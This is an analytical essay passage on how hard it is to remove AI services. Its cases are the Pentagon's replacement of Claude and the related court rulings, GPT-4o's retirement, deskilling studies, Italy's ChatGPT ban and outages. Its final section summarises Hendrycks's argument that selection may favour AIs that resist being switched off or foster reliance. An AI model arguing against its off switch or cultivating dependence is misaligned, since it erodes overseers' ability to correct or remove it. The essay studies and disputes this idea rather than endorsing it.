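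The biggest job was replacing Claude in Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting that the software company Palantir runs. Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. According to an October BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models to identify possible targets.

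Many people resisted the order. One technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still creating workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Other staff complied, and some went back to Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude used to do. Like the insurer's forty employees in year one, they could still do that work by hand.

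Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. That would put completion between February and August 2027, counting from Trump's order. The Pentagon says the work took a little over seven months. Saunders's estimate was for replacing a whole system, and putting a different model into an existing platform may need less approval. The Pentagon may also have hurried its own procedures, which an insurer could not do with a regulator's review.

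### Conflicting accounts of the removal

*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move off Anthropic was complete. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic products, and a spokesperson confirmed this to MeriTalk. The announcement came 220 days after Trump's order and 39 days after the six-month deadline.

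Several people told the BBC, however, that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was part of Maven. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem. Michael didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. If he was counting systems, one heavily used system among the remaining tenth could still do a lot of work. Some Maven users might also have kept access to Claude after another model became the main one. The BBC's sources were clearer that Claude was in general use in late September than that it was in use in Maven then, and one of them knew Maven from a demonstration earlier in the year. But if they meant that Claude was still running in Maven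 in late September, as the BBC's account implies, Michael was wrong to say that all of that work had moved.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Michael had written the memorandum that justified labelling Anthropic a risk, so a quick and easy removal suited him. Contractors who had built things on Claude, or liked it, had reason to emphasise the difficulty. Most of the work had probably moved by early September, with some use probably continuing for several weeks. The date Maven stopped using Claude remains uncertain.

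### What caused the delay

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the time the removal took shows that such tools "are not just plug and play". She is probably right about Maven, since Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. But the length of the delay is a poor measure of how hard it was to switch, because the department had other reasons to be slow.

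One is that many people preferred Claude. A contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Staff who like a tool may be slow to replace it even when switching is easy. The best evidence of this preference is the use of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April, more than five weeks after the order to leave. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos during the dispute, and the California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The expense and effort of removing an old product do not explain why a customer would adopt a new one from the same vendor.

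Preferences can also change. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, but the models had improved since March and people had had time to get used to them.

Another official told Vincent that he could do as much in 20 minutes at home, where he paid for Claude himself, as in four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where he could not build agents or connect a model to his inbox. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much better Claude was than its replacements, and a rival's model without those restrictions might have helped him nearly as much.

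Managers who followed Anthropic's two lawsuits could reasonably have put off an expensive change until the law was clearer. The company sued in two courts on 9 March. After an early ruling in its favour in California, the government took steps that allowed employees and contractors to continue using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order against the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

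Contractors also had to work out what the ban covered. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists several assurances from government lawyers, including that the designation at issue in California would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a military system. Some of the continued use may therefore have been within the rules.

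The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and the Pentagon used Claude in its operations. In a war, an error while switching software could kill people, so a commander might postpone the switch even if it were cheap and the replacement were equally good. Continued use in Iran shows that Claude was valuable at the time, but not that the military would have struggled to replace it in peacetime.

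The Pentagon had also relied on a single supplier, which Michael said would have been a mistake even without the dispute. If a rival's model had already been running on the classified networks, staff could have moved their work to it straight away. Instead, the department had to negotiate with new vendors and approve their models while it was removing Claude. It had agreements in place by 1 May, 63 days after the order and more than a quarter of the way through the removal. Some of that work gave the department a choice of vendors, and it would not have to repeat all of it to drop one of them.

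To separate the effect of the war from the difficulty of replacing Claude, researchers could compare military units that used it for similar work. For example, a unit fighting in Iran and another at a base in Kansas might both already have had an approved alternative. If the Kansas unit switched in three weeks and the other took six months, the war would be a better explanation for the slower switch than the difficulty of replacing Claude. The date the whole department finished switching can't separate the two causes.

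### The two court rulings

The two courts considered different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law used for that designation defines such a risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic had openly insisted on its contract terms, and she found no evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and should have heard the company's side before acting.

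Lin's findings also show that Anthropic has little control over a Claude model once the military has installed it. The company can't alter the model, shut it down or see what staff ask it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of an operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't. In this respect the Pentagon was less exposed than the insurer, whose vendor could merge two category codes with an update.

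The other case concerned a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers, among other things, the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude in the law's sense when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks.

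The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's motives were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In reply to the point that Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, the judges said that the Pentagon cannot use a model "trapped in amber" forever and that Anthropic decides how to train each new version. On this reasoning, a vendor that can't access its installed software still has influence over a customer that will need newer versions.

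Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A customer as powerful as the Pentagon may be able to threaten a vendor it depends on, which the insurer could hardly do.

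The rulings don't directly contradict each other. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to the Associated Press story *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, carried by myMotherLode. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but this decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin had accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, so even if Anthropic had won completely, the military would not have had to keep using Claude.

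The court was considering a vendor's intentional control over its product, because Anthropic had deliberately restricted what Claude would do and openly defended those restrictions. Although the majority's test disregards motive, it is therefore different from a test for unsought influence. The court did not have to decide whether a service could gain influence over the military that nobody intended.

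### Developments since October

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

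A win might not bring Claude back, because in October Emil Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

On 20 November an interviewer on CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said that it was not using Claude for "sort of war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is narrower than the October statement that all use had ceased. It does not rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in software, and in May Michael had described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government. He may have been speaking loosely, but the evidence that the military stopped using Claude in its operations is stronger than the evidence that the whole department stopped using it.

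### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a phase-out period. Many users protested, some under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use the old model again. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

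Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal. Some people had made GPT-4o part of their professional work, and others had grown attached to it as a companion. Lai also concluded that anger about losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

The posts can show why people protested, but not how common their feelings were. Someone who moved to GPT-5 without much trouble had no reason to write about it, and one unhappy user could write several posts. The posts also can't show whether anyone's work really suffered, or for how long. A study of dependence would need to sample all GPT-4o users, including those who didn't post, and follow them for some months after the change.

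The protesters depended on a particular model, which is narrower than depending on a supplier. OpenAI was still serving them, but they wanted GPT-4o, and no competitor could sell it to them. Someone who used GPT-4o to summarise documents could test GPT-5 on the same documents and might find it better, but someone who valued GPT-4o as a companion could find a more capable model a poor replacement.

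Users' attachment to GPT-4o also constrained OpenAI, which kept the model available for about six months after trying to withdraw it. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o had to seek this result. Its users campaigned to keep it because they liked it or had built their work around it. But OpenAI could wait, and it retired the model once few people were choosing it.

The 0.1% figure may understate people's attachment to GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could choose the model in ChatGPT after its return, and most people use ChatGPT for free. If OpenAI was counting all users, and one in twenty of them paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. That is still a small minority, but with 100 million daily users it would be 100,000 people, some of whom may have been as attached to the model as anyone in Lai's sample. The low share also doesn't show that everyone else switched easily, since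 some may have stopped using GPT-4o because they expected to lose it anyway.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, another new Anthropic model. Harris and Cho report that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began.

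This case is a weak test of whether customers can do without an AI service, because they had hardly had time to depend on it. A company that tests new models as carefully as Verint, the customer-service software firm, might not have finished testing Fable 5 by its third day, let alone connected other software to it or laid off staff. Most customers could presumably go back to what they were using on 8 June.

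A painless suspension would therefore have been likely whether or not AI services become hard to remove over the years, so it would be weak evidence about a service that customers had used for three years. Even the insurer, which became heavily dependent by year three, had almost no removal cost in year one. Serious disruption after three days would have been surprising, and would have suggested that dependence can form very quickly.

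The suspension was also temporary, and a short interruption can leave customers where they are even if they are able to leave. Suppose a company planned to use Fable 5 for a new product, each day's delay cost it £5,000, and moving the project to another model would cost £150,000. Waiting 19 days would cost £95,000, so it would make sense to wait. If the controls had lasted two months, moving would have been cheaper.

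The episode shows how little warning a customer may get. It also affected two models from the same vendor, so a customer who had kept Mythos 5 as a substitute for Fable 5 would have needed another plan.

### Delay, cost and eventual removal

Dependence slowed removal in the two cases where people had had time to build habits and workflows. The Pentagon missed its deadline, and OpenAI brought back a model it had meant to retire. But neither delay measures how hard it was to switch, because the Pentagon's staff were also dealing with a war and two lawsuits, and OpenAI was responding partly to people's affection for the model.

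Most of the evidence about how disruptive it was to leave is testimony. Military developers expected to lose their agents, staff did some searches by hand, and Palantir had to rebuild software. Without a total for money or lost output, we can't tell whether the disruption was large or small relative to the work involved. The Pentagon could also absorb losses that would ruin a smaller customer, and eight companies were willing to supply it with AI. An insurer with one engineer and a specialised triage service might fare much worse.

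The Pentagon says it eventually stopped using Claude for military operations, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In both cases, the people who decided to remove the service were able to do so. However, someone had to be willing to give the order, and that might never happen with a service that would be even more painful to lose.

In both cases, most of the work passed to other AI models. The Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic by signing up more AI vendors, and ChatGPT's users moved to newer models from OpenAI. But some staff went back to Excel for some of their tasks. The withdrawals are therefore evidence that users can cope with losing a particular model or vendor, with some delay and expense, but not that they could manage without AI.

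## Whether institutions could go back to working without AI

The Pentagon staff who went back to spreadsheets did so for only some of their tasks. A whole institution would have to do without AI if every service it could use failed at once, or if a regulator banned AI from its kind of work. It might also choose to do without AI if it found that all the available models made the same serious mistake. Competition between vendors would help little in any of these cases.

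### How the cost of going back grows

General dependence on AI can develop without anyone choosing it. People get worse at tasks they no longer do, and those who join later never learn them. Managers stop updating manual procedures that nobody uses, and cut the spare staff who would have carried them out. Cheap AI processing also encourages an institution to take on more work than its people could handle without it.

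A rough measure of the output at stake is

removal cost = L × M

where L is the output lost per month and M is the number of months needed to rebuild the capacity to work without AI. This leaves out the wages of new staff, which come on top.

Each of the insurer's original forty employees triaged 10,000 claims a year. Suppose that anyone who knows the work can train three others in six months while still doing it. If the insurer lost the AI service in year one, the forty would work more slowly for a month and fall behind on a tenth of the claims. By year three the forty have left, but ten fraud investigators who know the work could handle a quarter of the claims while training thirty colleagues over six months.

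By year six the insurer has also automated fraud investigation, and only two of its staff still know how to triage claims. It has started selling cheap cover for phones and bicycles, and the many small claims this brings in have tripled the total to 1.2 million a year. Handling them by hand would take 120 people. The number of staff who can triage could grow from 2 to 8 after six months, 32 after a year and 128 after eighteen months.

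| | Year one | Year three | Year six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims arriving each month | 33,000 | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| People who can triage | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Claims left unsorted each month (L) | 3,300 | 25,000 | 98,000 |
| Months to rebuild (M) | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Removal cost in claims | 3,300 | 150,000 | 1,764,000 |

Between years three and six, the monthly loss grows about fourfold and the rebuilding time threefold, so the total loss from removing the AI grows nearly twelvefold. The formula's result is slightly too high, because the first trainees start work before the last finish training. Allowing for that, the year-six total is about 1.6 million claims.

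The main obstacle is a shortage of trained people, not the cost, since triage by hand costs only £4 a claim in wages. If this insurer alone had to give up AI, it could recruit from a rival or pay one to do the work, but a ban would leave every insurer short of staff at once.

The insurer could reduce its losses by dropping phone and bicycle cover, which would bring it back to 33,000 claims a month. It would then need only 40 people and would have 32 of them after a year. But customers who could not afford insurance before would lose it again. Much of the year-six removal cost therefore reflects how useful the service has been.

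### Skill loss among doctors

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. AI software can analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They examined only the colonoscopies that doctors performed without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

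*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later group. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

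The study was not a randomised experiment, so the software may not have caused the drop. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, and detection may vary with the season or have been changing anyway. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the study covered one AI system and only very experienced doctors. Budzyń and colleagues themselves stressed the limits of an observational study, according to a press release on Scimex.

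Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to draw a box around one. That habit would still harm patients if the software failed, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after the software has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

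| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary and quick to reverse. Pedersen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had the software, which fits the idea that they were looking less actively.

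The Norwegian result is only moderately reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their normal improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also performed fewer than thirty colonoscopies each in the last period.

These doctors all kept practising most of what a colonoscopy involves, since they still held the camera, examined the bowel and decided what to remove. But the insurer's employees stopped triaging claims altogether, and these studies can't show how quickly people would recover a skill they had not used for five years.

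### People who learn with AI

New staff might learn more from AI than they lose by relying on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of doctors who had trained with and without detection software. Those who had trained with it did better on measures of quality. But the study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

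Larger experiments with other tasks suggest the opposite. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance at first, but people then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and miss the experience of working through problems. Because the trials were randomised, they are better evidence of cause than the Polish study. However, someone who gives up sooner may still have the skill, and might persist again after a few days without AI.

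The results may differ because the tools give different kinds of help. Detection software points to a possible growth and leaves the doctor to judge it, so a trainee gets practice and immediate feedback. A chatbot can do the whole task, and the insurer's service is closer to that because it returns a finished score. A new employee could approve thousands of scores without learning how to produce one.

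### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italian programmers with programmers in Austria and France, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, the code-sharing site. It reports that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

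That figure refers only to releases of finished versions of programs. On a typical day, about 2.4% of programmers who listed an employer or other organisation made a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity did not change significantly, nor did any activity among programmers who listed no organisation. The drop in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

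Many Italians quickly got round the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers released less because they were spending time regaining access. If so, the quick recovery shows how easy the ban was to evade, and is weak evidence of how well programmers worked without ChatGPT.

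*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that analysis with a larger one covering over 36,000 people. It found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. But the paper counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include veteran programmers who were new to the site.

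A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It studied 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it, and found that productivity fell by 6.4%, with the largest losses among novices. The longer period should capture effects that four days would miss, since a programmer may spend weeks designing and testing something before publishing it.

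Bonabi and colleagues also found an 8.4% fall in what they call skill acquisition, which they measured by programmers' use of languages new to them. This measure may partly capture dependence, because a person can use ChatGPT to write a program in an unfamiliar language without being able to write one alone.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that nobody knows how many of the programmers had used ChatGPT before the ban. ChatGPT was four months old, and Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. The ban is therefore evidence about losing one new service when others exist. Programmers who had worked with AI for years and then lost all of it might fare much worse.

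### Outages and days without AI

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, ChatGPT's problems began at about 10:58 a.m. Eastern time, and all three services had fully recovered by 3:38 p.m. Cursor, a coding tool that can use models from several vendors, also had problems because both Claude and Grok were failing. Google's Gemini had narrower problems, so some people could have switched to it.

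OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's failure, and SpaceX blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre for Grok's. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the services may have shared an undisclosed dependency. If two vendors are each down 1% of the time, a customer who uses both will lose both at once for about an hour a year if the failures are independent, and for about 88 hours if every failure has a shared cause.

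The 340,000 reports came from people who complained to an outage-tracking site, and nobody has measured how much work they lost. Most office tasks can wait five hours, so even an institution with no way of working by hand might lose very little. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on an earlier ChatGPT outage in December 2024, found both practical reliance and emotional attachment in Reddit discussions. Like the posts about GPT-4o, those discussions can't show how common either was.

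*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to give them up for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The participants recorded each time they wanted to use AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

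They could do much of their work, but more slowly and sometimes less well. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work late because finding materials took longer than she expected. Others postponed tasks until the study ended. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. For her, going back would have meant learning to code for the first time.

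The disruption also had benefits. Some people found colleagues more helpful than AI, and several felt that work they had done alone was more their own. Oh et al. interpret the disruption mainly as a sign that people had organised their work around AI, and caution against treating it as a loss of skill.

The researchers chose people who depended heavily on AI, so most workers would probably have coped better. But the participants knew the study would end in four days, and putting off a task works only if AI is coming back. A longer withdrawal would also affect colleagues and customers, whom the study did not follow.

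### Electricity, satellite navigation and banking software

Most societies already depend on technologies they could not practically remove. A modern hospital could not go back to working without electricity, and few people regard this as a loss of control. Hospitals prepare for power cuts by installing generators, which replace one source of electricity with another. Similarly, the insurer could keep a small AI model on its own computers. That would help if its vendors failed, but not if a regulator banned AI triage or if the backup made the same mistake as the vendors' models.

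Satellite navigation is a closer comparison because it has replaced a skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in detail, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. The navy could do this fairly easily because sextants and textbooks still existed and other institutions, such as the US Merchant Marine Academy, had never stopped teaching the subject, so there were still plenty of trainers. A skill can survive in a few places even when most people have given it up, but somebody has to pay people there to keep practising.

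Old banking software is hard to replace because many other programs rely on it and few engineers still understand it. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December, even though it was only changing from one computer system to another. It could not have served its five million customers with paper ledgers because, like the insurer in year six, it had far more work than its staff could do by hand.

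These cases support people who see AI as an ordinary technology. A useful tool can become impractical to remove without leaving anyone worse off. But a power company can only raise its prices; it has no say in which patients a hospital treats. Satellite navigation does make suggestions, but a driver can see when she has arrived in the wrong street. The insurer can't check the service's judgement as easily.

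### Planning a removal without the old experts

To return to human triage, the insurer's managers would have to decide how many people to hire, which claims could wait and how accurate the new staff must be. The forty employees could have answered these questions in year one, but by year six the managers would have little information except the scores from the AI service they wanted to remove.

Past claims would be less useful for training new inspectors than an insurer might expect. Suppose an AI service has sent 70% of the insurer's claims straight to payment for five years. No inspector looked at those claims, so nobody knows how many were fraudulent. If a trainee flags one of them in a practice exercise, the insurer can't tell from its records whether she has spotted a fraud that the service missed or made a mistake. The insurer could have prevented this by sending a random 1% of claims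 to an inspector, whatever score the service gave them. It would then have had thousands of inspected cases each year to judge both the service and the people who might replace it.

Before ending the service, the managers could also have the AI draft a manual, explain its decisions on old files and set exercises for trainees. This might shorten the rebuilding time considerably, and earlier technologies couldn't help in this way. But the managers would need some warning, which they would probably have before a ban but not before a sudden failure. It would also be a poor method if the insurer was removing the service because the AI's judgement was bad, since the new staff would learn the same mistakes.

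A regulator could face a similar problem if its own analysts relied on AI to assess the insurance market, because they might struggle to judge whether a ban was worth the disruption. General dependence comes closest here to the prediction in the gradual disempowerment argument.

### Keeping people in practice

Airlines have relied on automation for decades, and an autopilot handles most of a typical flight, but pilots maintain their flying skills by regularly practising emergencies in simulators. This has not always been enough. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots stalled the aircraft, although it could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. Airlines and regulators responded with more training in manual flying and in recovering from stalls. The accident shows that a fallback can fail if people have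 not practised it in realistic conditions.

Hospitals keep paper procedures for when their computers fail. In May 2021 criminals disabled the computer systems of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals used paper records and kept treating emergencies, but they cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to restore all its servers. Staff had lost their electronic records and communications, but they still knew how to examine and treat patients. A hospital whose staff could no longer read scans without AI would have had a harder time.

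The insurer could have thirty people from other departments triage claims by hand for four weeks a year to keep up the skill. At £40,000 a year per person, their time would cost about £92,000 a year. In year six, those thirty could handle a quarter of the claims immediately and train the other ninety people in six months. The backlog would reach 450,000 claims, compared with about 1.6 million if only two people knew the work.

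If each unsorted claim costs the insurer £20 in complaints, fraud and late payments, the practice would save nearly £23 million in an emergency. It would be worth paying for if the chance of having to do without AI was more than about 0.4% a year. It would add only 8p to the cost of each claim, so competition would hardly force the insurer to drop it. But a manager who has never seen the service fail may cut the practice to save the £92,000, unless the law requires it, as it requires airlines to train their pilots.

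## Whether selection favours services that are hard to remove

If a company can cancel one AI service with an email but would need eighteen months to replace another, it will probably cancel the easier one first, even if both are equally useful. Many such decisions could entrench the services that are harder to remove, even without any attempt to entrench them.

### Two services that lose users at different rates

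Suppose two equally useful services start with 10,000 users each and gain no new ones. Each month 1% of the remaining users leave the sticky service and 3% leave its rival, which is easier to leave. After t months, the sticky service's share of all remaining users is

share = 0.99^t / (0.99^t + 0.97^t)

After 24 months, the sticky service has about 7,860 users and its rival has about 4,810, so its share is 62%. After 60 months, it has about 5,470 users and its rival has about 1,610, so its share is 77%. Its share has grown even though both services have lost users and neither service has changed.

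The example leaves out new users, quality and price. Suppose each service also attracts 300 new users a month. Its user count levels off when departures match arrivals, so the sticky service settles at 300 / 0.01 = 30,000 users and its rival at 300 / 0.03 = 10,000. The sticky service's share then levels off at 75% instead of approaching 100%. But if the rival is better or cheaper and attracts 900 new users a month, it also settles at 30,000, so the sticky service can match its rival's size with a third as many new users.

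Careful buyers could cancel this advantage by asking how they would leave before they sign up. If two-thirds of the sticky service's prospective customers turned it down for that reason, it would attract only 100 customers a month and level off at 10,000. European banks and insurers already have to plan their exit from critical suppliers. But the cost of removing a service is harder for buyers to see than its price, because it depends on what their own engineers will build around the service over several years.

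### How stickiness could spread

The example only shows selection among services that already exist. For later services to become harder to remove, they would have to inherit whatever kept the earlier ones in use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive or spread, and later generations must resemble earlier ones.

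AI services could meet all three conditions for selection. One triage service might return its scores in a common format, while another uses its own codes, making it harder for customers to leave. Rivals then copy designs that have lasted, and product managers keep features linked to high renewal rates in the next version. Training data can also pass on the trait if a vendor trains its next model on ratings from current users, since those ratings come only from people who stayed. Hendrycks points out that later versions only need to resemble earlier ones, which can happen without biological reproduction.

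Suppose new vendors enter the market in the example after two years, and each copies the service used by a randomly chosen user. About 62% of them will copy the sticky design because it is common. According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), companies can copy successful AI software at once and reuse its components in many systems. That would help sticky designs spread faster, but it would do the same for routing software, which makes leaving easier.

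Selection between services can act only on differences between them. If every triage service on the market leads insurers to let their staff go, insurers will lose those staff whichever service wins. The argument therefore applies mainly to supplier dependence. It applies to general dependence only if services differ in how well they keep staff practised at making their own judgements. One service might ask an employee for her judgement before showing its score, while another shows the score straight away. An insurer whose staff kept making their own judgements could more easily return to working by hand, and so could more easily cancel the service.

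### Selection by breeders

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI. He expects the most successful designs to be "selfish", meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Self-preservation is one trait he thinks would help them spread. He thinks owners are less likely to switch off an AI that has become part of daily operations than one that is simple to deactivate. An AI could reach that position without doing anything to bring it about. But Hendrycks adds that an AI might argue against having an easy off switch, or make its operators rely on it, which customers' habits alone would not explain.

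One of his own examples suggests that being hard to remove may not be enough to keep a product in use. Microsoft prevented people from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. Yet people stopped using it as it became slow and incompatible with newer sites, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. People could open another browser without uninstalling Internet Explorer. The insurer can't ignore its triage service in the same way, because three other programs need the scores.

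The main published objection, made by Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that people do the selecting. They accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals. Companies decide which AI models to develop and release, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Companies also copy ideas from each other and redesign products from scratch, which weakens the comparison with natural selection. Boudry and Friederich add that aircraft and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, partly because of regulation and customers' demand for safety. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without human control could become very dangerous.

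This is a good reply to the claim that markets will breed AI systems that crave dominance, but a weaker one to the claim about entrenchment. A breeder who rejects every dog that bites may still produce dogs that families can't bear to give up. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's idea of unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without planning to, by keeping the animals they favour. Customers who cancel whatever is easiest to cancel similarly favour services that are hard to remove, without planning to. The comparison with aircraft is also weaker here, because passengers hear about crashes, while customers may not discover how hard a service is to remove until they try to leave.

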